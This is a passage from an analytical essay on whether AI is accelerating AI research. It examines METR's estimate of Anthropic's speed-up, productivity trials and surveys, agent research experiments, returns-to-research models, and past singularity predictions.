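The result is less certain than the interval suggests. EconoTimes reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its method, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement allows for some of this uncertainty. Most of its team believe that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

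Part of the estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. A few weeks earlier, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that the model codenamed Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore comes from adding models to the same trend and is not a sign that the pace rose within those weeks.

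The size of the speed-up depends just as much on the starting rate, which METR thinks may have been unusually slow. For example, if Anthropic's index rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and 28.5 points in the year after, the speed-up would be 1.9-fold. But if a temporary problem had reduced the earlier rate from a normal 20 points a year to 15, the speed-up over the normal rate would be only about 1.4-fold.

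The public record partly supports this worry. On Epoch's scale, the best available model improved by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is close to the trend since 2024. So progress in the industry's best public models hardly sped up, while Anthropic's index rose at nearly twice its old rate. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, which it can do only once, or the acceleration may show mainly in models it has not released, or both.

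The AECI also mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, so training can raise the index faster than it improves other abilities. According to Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. If progress at choosing goals has not sped up, the figure of 1.9 overstates how fast Anthropic is approaching a system that can do research by itself.

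Some evidence suggests an error in the other direction. According to company figures discussed in Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Zvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it the general skills that would raise its AECI score. The research test looks noisy, though, because Claude Mythos 5, which came out after the preview, scored only 50.3%.

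These figures are also relevant to Anthropic's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can reach such a threshold through a single large speed-up, so crossing it would not show that the pace of progress will keep rising.

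### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It has no decisive evidence for this number, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

If the pace doubled and AI provided 80% of the increase, AI's contribution was worth 80% of the old pace, and without it the pace would have risen by about 20%. But if the pace actually rose to only 1.3 times its old level, the same share is worth 24% of the old pace, and if it tripled, 160%. The guess of 80% is therefore much less informative than it sounds, because even if it is right, AI's contribution could differ nearly sevenfold depending on the true acceleration.

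METR is more confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start to grow faster, so faster compute growth did not cause the speed-up. This makes the result more surprising, because compute had been responsible for much of the earlier progress. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, says that a marked acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in other inputs.

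To see why, suppose that half of the old pace of 15 points a year came from growth in compute. If compute keeps growing as before, it still provides 7.5 points. For the total to reach 30, the contribution from everything else has to triple, from 7.5 points to 22.5. The faster pace still relies on compute, too. If Anthropic could no longer afford more of it, progress would drop from 30 points a year to 22.5, even if AI remained just as helpful.

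Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a much smaller speed-up for the year, only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. They changed their minds after seeing data that isn't public, which is some evidence, though it would be stronger if they could explain what convinced them.

### Why staff report gains of twelvefold

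Anthropic's employees believe AI helps them far more than a doubling of progress would suggest. The Indian Express reported that in informal Slack polls in October, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. Staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain a few months earlier.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because respondents gave them little thought. In a May review (METR, 2026), it had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Output counts can also mislead. Anthropic says that its engineers now merge eight times as much code per person, but acknowledges that this overstates the gain in productivity.

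Even accurate answers would not mean that the company makes progress 12 times faster. Suppose that half of the time needed to improve a model goes into work by staff, and the other half into waiting for training runs and experiments that AI can't shorten:

| Speed of staff work | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.71 |
| 12 | 1.85 |
| 24 | 1.92 |
| no limit | 2 |

In this example, a twelvefold gain for each person is compatible with overall progress at slightly less than double the old pace, which is close to METR's estimate. But it would also mean the acceleration was nearly over. Going from sixfold to twelvefold raised the overall pace by only 8%, and no further improvement in staff work could raise it to more than twice the original pace.

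The example may be too pessimistic, because staff may find ways around some of the waiting, or the twelvefold figure may be wrong. Each explanation is consistent with a doubling today, but they lead to different expectations for next year.

### Google and OpenAI report less

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about Google. It finds that AI has automated some components of AI research, but that people remain involved and the process as a whole has not accelerated significantly.

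Automating parts of research can easily leave its overall pace almost unchanged. If AI halved the time needed for a fifth of the work, research would go only 11% faster. Few people would call a speedup that small significant, and it would be very hard to detect in a company's progress from one model to the next.

Google and METR largely agree on how people use AI. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and EconoTimes reports METR's finding that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on its own. Google and METR differ on how much this assistance speeds up research. METR is an outside group that assessed only Anthropic, while Google was describing itself, and the two may define acceleration differently.

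If the difference is real, Anthropic may have better AI for research or use it more. Alternatively, part of its surge may have had causes specific to the company, such as catching up. Those causes would reduce the share of the speed-up that we can credit to AI, and they would eventually run out.

OpenAI has published figures on research tasks that its agents complete without help. Naam, who compared the ECI with METR's time horizons, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In September, OpenAI reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed. But that same month, the company said it had built a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

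A flat success rate is some evidence against rapid improvement in AI's research ability, but it can hide progress if researchers assign harder tasks as the models improve. Suppose agents at first complete 60% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and two-thirds of their tasks are easy. Their overall success rate is 50%. If they improve to 80% and 50%, but researchers now give them only hard tasks, the overall rate is still 50%. Sorting tasks by length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Testing every new model on the same tasks would provide better evidence, though a company would have to keep those tasks out of its training data.

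### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic tracks its reliance on AI more directly, by estimating the share of its AI R&D that Claude leads under human supervision. It estimated this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate would also change if the models started rating the same work higher or lower.

In a post that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But two figures six months apart aren't enough to determine the date. If the share grows by 25 percentage points every half-year, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If it instead follows an S-curve, with a first reading of exactly 1% and odds that keep rising at the same rate, it passes 90% in February 2027. The share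 may also level off well below 100% if the remaining work requires judgement that Claude still lacks.

The index also measures who leads the work, not how fast it gets done. The work that AI doesn't do limits the overall speed, so research could go at most 1.35 times faster if AI did 26% of the work, and at most ten times faster if AI did 90%. So if the index rose steadily, the pace of research could rise sharply, especially as the index approached 100%.

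But a company can hand over its research to AI only once. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. That share can't exceed 100%, so it can now grow by less than a quarter. A similar rise in the share of research that Claude leads would bring forward years of unusually fast progress, but that rise would end too. After that, whether progress kept accelerating would depend on the returns parameter r.

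### A doubled pace or a pace that keeps doubling

A company that has doubled its pace of progress once is in a very different position from one whose pace doubles every year. Suppose that an index used to rise 15 points a year and that its pace then jumps to 30. If it stays there, the index gains 60 points in two years. If the pace also doubles every year from then on, the gain after t years is:

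30 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

which is about 130 points after two years. The extra speed might also fade. In the table, the fading path starts at 30 points a year, but its lead over the old pace halves every year.

| Time since the jump | Old pace | Fading boost | Steady at 30 a year | Pace doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| 1 year | 15 | 26 | 30 | 43 |
| 2 years | 30 | 46 | 60 | 130 |
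| 3 years | 45 | 64 | 90 | 303 |

In growth theory, the fading path is a level effect. It occurs if AI makes researchers more productive once and then stops improving as an assistant. Even the steady path therefore requires AI's help to keep increasing, just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. Only the last path, on which AI's help grows faster than the difficulty, heads towards an intelligence explosion.

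A single year of data can show that the pace is higher than before, if the old rate is a fair baseline, but not whether the pace is still rising. In the earlier example, the index gained 28.5 points in the year to October 2026. The pace may have jumped to 28.5 points a year in October 2025 and stayed there, or it may have climbed evenly from 15 to 42 over the year, which gives the same total. The two paths are never more than 3.4 points apart, while Claude Mythos Preview alone was almost six points above Anthropic's earlier trend. Scatter of that size could easily hide the difference. But the pace today is 1.9 times the old one on the first path, and 2.8 times and still rising on the second.

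METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, and lists them among the reasons it may be underestimating the acceleration. But even a clear rise in pace through the year would not show that the pace will keep rising. Researchers were learning to use new tools that year and handing over more of their work, so the pace could have risen month by month because of a change that ends once everyone has made it.

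The strongest reason to expect more acceleration is that METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. From this and the lack of strong diminishing returns, METR concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, it says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in the result. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the result, so outsiders cannot check which limits METR considered or how close they are. A year without obstacles would allow a great deal of progress, but the paths in the table take several years to separate.

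Another year of comparable data should be enough to detect a pace that doubles every year or to rule one out. By October 2027, the steady path and the path with a yearly doubling would be 13 points apart, more than twice Mythos's distance above its trend. A milder acceleration would be much harder to detect. If the pace rose by 20% a year, the index would gain 33 points in the first year instead of 30, and the gap would take two years to reach 12 points.

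By then the index may no longer work. So far, five points have corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that continues, even the steady path's 60 points would mean 12 doublings in two years. A horizon of one working week would become about 80 working years, and no one can time people on tasks of that length. The path with a yearly doubling would put the horizon at more than a million years. Long before either point, METR and the companies would need a measure of acceleration other than the difficulty of test problems, such as how much computing power and human work each further improvement requires.

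## Experiments on AI-assisted research and estimates of diminishing returns

The most direct way to measure how much human work AI saves is a randomised trial, in which chance decides when people may use it. The best-known trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks randomly assigned to allow AI took 19% longer than the others.

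The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even after finishing they thought it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%.

The trial used tools from early 2025, so its finding of a slowdown is out of date. The participants' misjudgement of their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence about AI's effect on research comes from people making the same kind of estimate, as Anthropic's employees did when they reported a twelvefold gain.

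### Why a second trial failed

METR (2026), the nonprofit that ran that trial, reported in February on a second one, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

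METR does not trust these numbers. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if participants hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three, which is about 30% overall. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

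METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. This kind of trial misses more of AI's benefit as AI becomes more useful. So we can't use the two trials to measure how fast AI's help is growing, which we would need to know to predict an acceleration.

Surveys avoid that problem but are again subject to misjudgement. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR suspects these figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Even at face value, the estimates rise by 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, so respondents expected AI's help to keep growing, but more slowly.

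### A company that doubled its output of code

Longer studies of ordinary work can show whether the gains last. In June 2025, a manager at a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, which met the target.

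AI may not have caused all of that rise. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. However, the company did not choose at random who would adopt AI, and the size of the estimate depends on the statistical method.

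A gain that builds up could come from developers learning to use the tools, in which case it will stop growing once they have learned, or from improvements in the AI models, in which case it may keep growing. He and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by looking for jumps in output after three major model releases. But they found an equally large jump after a fake release date, in a month without a new model. The study therefore shows that AI's help grew for most of a year, but not whether the cause of that growth can last.

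The growth was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. OpenAI's records have a similar pattern. According to the futurist Ramez Naam, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the small units of text that language models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Some of the extra tokens may have gone into better experiments or other work, so the gap is not a clean measure of waste.

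Code review became the slow step. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. The measures that He and colleagues used showed no sudden drop in quality, but they would miss slower damage.

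The study counts changes to code and doesn't measure what they achieved. Research also requires review, because someone has to decide whether a result is true and worth building on. If AI speeds up only the production of results, the speed of that review will limit the pace of discovery.

### Agents on unanswered research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement directly, using the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to graphics chips. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference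 submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents also began with sensible hypotheses that resembled the authors' own first ideas.

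The agents ran into trouble once a hypothesis failed. Each started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the test failed, and moved on to a less interesting one. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

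Kirgis and colleagues then gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software for running agents. It used its whole budget in just over two days, but many of the same failures recurred. Faster engineering helps an agent little if it abandons good ideas too early, because it only reaches the weak ones sooner.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking a runaway is unlikely in the near future. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The study is therefore good evidence of what two models could do in the summer of 2026, but weak evidence of how long the gap will last.

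It is also unclear how much AI companies depend on this kind of research. Agents have beaten experts at tasks with a definite score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. If most progress comes from improving such scores, agents could speed it up greatly even if they could not write a good paper.

OpenAI's records suggest that agents still sometimes need help even with short research tasks. Naam reports that OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row and could not recover from a failure would succeed only 22% of the time. The longest tasks that the models completed 80% of the time took people about 15 minutes. The equivalent figure on METR's tests is about four hours, as estimated from GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Part of this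 16-fold gap may come from differences between the tasks.

### Estimates of r for AI software

These studies measure how AI helps people now. To predict what happens after AI takes over the research, we need to know the returns parameter r, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate without extra chips.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates from several fields. Most compare how quickly programs' computing or data requirements fell with how quickly the number of researchers grew.

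| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the most relevant figure in the table could be above or below 1. The last estimate is much rougher. Eth and Davidson divided the typical improvement in algorithms, 28% a year, by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. But nearly half of the algorithm families in that data hardly improved, which implies an r near zero for them.

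For AI software as a whole, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the figures in the table because the studies leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, each of which might double r. Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because AI companies would have to make discoveries without the growing supply of chips that earlier researchers had. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range is consistent with progress either accelerating or fading.

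A feedback loop that fades could still be dramatic at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. Someone who saw only the initial jump in pace could easily mistake it for the beginning of a singularity.

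### Why the same data give different answers

If software and research input both grow exponentially, r is the doubling time of research input divided by the doubling time of software. Both doubling times are hard to measure. One estimate is that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If research input doubled every year, that interval would put r between 0.86 and 2.4.

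Measuring research input is even harder, because it isn't obvious what to count. Suppose software doubles every eight months, the number of researchers every 24 months, and the computing power for experiments every six months:

1. If only people count as research input, r is 24 ÷ 8 = 3.
2. If people and computing power count equally, their combined input doubles every 9.6 months, so r is 1.2.
3. If the supply of chips then stops growing, better software multiplies only the researchers. They provide half of the input, so the effective value of r is 0.6.
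4. If better software also reduces the computing power that each experiment needs, the same chips can run more experiments, and r returns to 1.2.

All four cases have the same historical record, but progress accelerates in three and fades in one. To resolve the disagreement, we would need to know what caused software to improve, not just how fast it improved.

Eth and Davidson also raise the possibility that each larger generation of computers gave researchers a new set of easy ideas, because nobody had yet designed algorithms for that scale. If so, estimates based on past data include a long series of one-off boosts from growing computing power. With a fixed supply of chips, those boosts would end, and r could fall well below its historical value.

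Training time is another limit, since a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If software became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could train a model with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time. They suggest that repeated savings might eventually bring training time close to zero. Ord points out that growth could reach infinity only if the whole cycle of improvement, not just training, shortened rapidly towards zero. Progress could still become much faster without that.

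### Can more researchers replace more chips?

Step 3 above assumed that researchers and computing power contribute fixed shares to research. But extra researchers might be a good substitute for computing power, or nearly useless without it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits research output.

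The table shows how much research gets done when the number of AI researchers grows but computing power stays the same. It gives the two inputs equal weight and starts from 1.

| AI researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 2 | no limit | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI researchers could at most double the pace of research, so automation would be a one-off boost. If σ is 2, a thousand times as many researchers would speed it up 266-fold.

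Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They fitted two versions of the model, but the results were inconclusive. Such data could hardly settle the question, because growing companies hire researchers and buy chips at the same time. They have little reason to hire a thousand times as many researchers without buying more chips, so their past behaviour is very weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

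Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers might get round a shortage of chips by finding errors before running an experiment, stopping it as soon as the result is clear, or learning from smaller models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. That supports the idea of learning from smaller models, but predicting how a known method behaves at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new method will still work there.

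### A thousand agents on one problem

Even with enough chips, extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. Models differ widely in how much they assume extra researchers speed up progress. In Eth and Davidson's simple model, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. Naam points out that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes a stronger effect, in which doubling the research workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. With a thousand times as many researchers, progress would be 1,000 times faster on the first assumption and about 14,000 times faster on the second. If the rate of progress instead rises with the tenth root of the number of researchers, it would only double.

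Naam argues that experiments with teams of AI agents support something even weaker. He says that extra agents solve many separate problems faster, but that on harder problems each added agent soon helps less, and the total gain may level off. The best evidence he has found suggests that each doubling of the number of agents improves results by a fixed amount at most. He concedes that there are fewer experiments than he would like.

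Returns this weak would eventually end an acceleration, but perhaps not immediately. In both cases in the table, each doubling of software doubles the number of agents and makes the next doubling 20% harder. Research speed rises with the square root of the number of agents in the first case, and by the starting speed each time the number of agents doubles in the second.

| Doubling of software | Square root: months needed | Fixed amount: months needed |
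|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| 4th | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 6th | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 11th | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 21st | 0.4 | 22 |

In the second case, progress is faster at first and then slows. By the sixth doubling, software is 64 times better, and the two cases still look much the same. An observer could not tell from the pace of progress up to that point which path AI was on, and would need to know how the returns to extra agents change.

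OpenAI recently reported that about 10,000 agents, working together for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This seems to contradict Naam. But as Naam replies, we can't infer how much each agent contributed from their number, since nobody has reported what 100 agents would have achieved.

Mathematics also suits large teams of agents unusually well. If each agent independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a proof, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 agents succeeds, and with 10,000 agents a success is almost certain. Someone still has to recognise the success, but that is easier with a proof than with a research paper. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, while one outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early ones. Since both final papers were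 bad, we can't tell whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds to the theory a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, which better technology can raise. If this limit grows at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual test for acceleration still applies. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it grows even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. So in this model an r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

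### How strong is the feedback loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They estimate AI's effect on research productivity at about 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That effect would have to rise about 1.7-fold to reach their threshold of 15%.

Their verdict depends heavily on their assumption that r is about 1. In the ideas equation, a higher r means that the next improvement takes less extra research effort. If we set r at 2 and keep the rest of their calculation, the threshold falls to about 7%, which AI has already passed. At an r of 0.5, it rises to about 32%. Both values of r lie within Eth and Davidson's range. The 9% is also uncertain. It relies on engineers' reports, and if those engineers overestimate their gains, as the programmers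 in the 2025 trial did, the loop is weaker than it looks.

Naam thinks that even if AI did all of the research itself, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger for AI to run away. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but doubts it can run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. His argument depends on today's diminishing returns continuing after full automation. The returns he cites from OpenAI come from a period when people still directed the work and chips were scarce. If people were the main limit, full automation would remove it, and the returns to using more AI could rise sharply. Naam's pessimism is much better founded if the main limit was chips.

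According to Naam, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel emphasises AI's "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer". Both are advantages over human researchers. When one agent learns something useful, a company can in principle give that knowledge to every copy. This could remove much of the burden of knowledge that may have slowed human research.

But the case for acceleration from these advantages assumes that many copies will have many different ideas. Copies of one model share its knowledge and blind spots, so a million of them may all abandon a good hypothesis for the same bad reason. A company could vary its agents' training or instructions, but this may not be enough to make their ideas differ easily, since even a model from a different company made many of the same mistakes in Kirgis and colleagues' rerun.

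Part of the disagreement is only about words. In a METR post (2026), Cunningham and one of his co-authors complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" with very different meanings. Naam lists meanings that range from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway towards superintelligence. He accepts that the first has already happened, so evidence that AI speeds up research does not contradict him unless it also shows that each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner, without a matching increase in people or chips.

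## The record of singularity predictions and of predictions of slowdown

People have been setting dates for a singularity since at least 1909, and many of those dates have passed. Sceptics often take these failures as a reason to dismiss today's forecasts, but sceptics have also wrongly predicted ceilings and slowdowns.

### Dates that have passed

In an essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, the historian Henry Adams (1909) divided history into phases of thought and assumed that each lasted the square root of the number of years in the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years had led to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last about 17.5 years and an "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the limit would come in about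 2025.

Both dates have passed, and the method could not have worked anyway, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit used to measure it. Adams counted in years. If he had counted in months, the mechanical phase would have lasted 3,600 months and the electric phase 60, and thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay. Counting in decades would have given 1978. Adams did allow that the last phase might lead only to an indefinitely long stationary period.

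Von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026, which also came from a formula, has now passed too.

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) traces how Good's guesses at the date of an ultraintelligent machine changed. In 1959 Good thought a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century, and in 1970 he put it at 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994.

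All of these dates have passed without such a machine. This counts least against the 1965 forecast, because it called the machine only more likely than not, and forecasts made with that little confidence should be wrong fairly often. The failures also do not weaken Good's argument from machine design, because it never included a date.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used a trend. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that he estimated the computing power of the brain and then worked out when a machine of that power would be affordable. His answer changed several times:

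| When he made the estimate | Brain's power (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, built by a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
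| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

In the 1970s Moravec's colleagues thought him horribly pessimistic because he estimated that AI needed a million times more computing power than they had. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. The first dates Moravec predicted were still too early, partly because nobody funded the giant projects they depended on and partly because he later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold. He had found that transistors became a hundred times cheaper every decade, so the higher estimate alone would delay the date by about ten years.

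Moravec set out the final estimate in an online chapter, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*:

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second.
2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion.

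His hardware forecast has done well. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines of this power in the 2020s. By 2022, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card already provided about half of his target computing power per $1,000.

According to *Hans Moravec*, an entry in a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, Moravec also predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. He got the processing power almost exactly right, but human-level AI did not follow. So a forecaster can extend a trend correctly and still be wrong about what it will lead to. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, and that forecast is still open.

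### Dates that are still open

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled a feedback loop decades before economists took up the subject. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

- c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines of equal ability. It starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1.
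- R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, one year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has.
- A is a constant, chosen so that the price of computing halves every four years while c is 1.

More researchers make computing cheaper, which makes it possible to fund more researchers. At R = 0.1, the research community becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, this takes less than five years, and with a tenth of the spending, it takes about 21.

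Solomonoff estimated that 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. If someone then spent $10 million a year, his equations would reach infinity in about 2036. He didn't take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying, but he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold.

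The 2036 date has not yet passed, but the model behind it fits later evidence poorly. Computing has become cheaper about twice as fast as Solomonoff assumed. With costs halving every two years, his equations would have reached infinity in about 2012. He also assumed that doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the rate of improvement (φ = 1 in the ideas equation), but chipmakers needed 18 times as much research just to keep Moore's law steady.

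Solomonoff knew that cheap hardware would not be enough. He thought the most critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to 50 years to develop. A later transcriber added up the ranges for all his milestones and got 2022 to 2076 for the last one. A range that wide offers little guidance and is hard to prove wrong.

Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The 30 years have passed, as the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future pointed out this autumn, but the range ending in 2030 has four years left.

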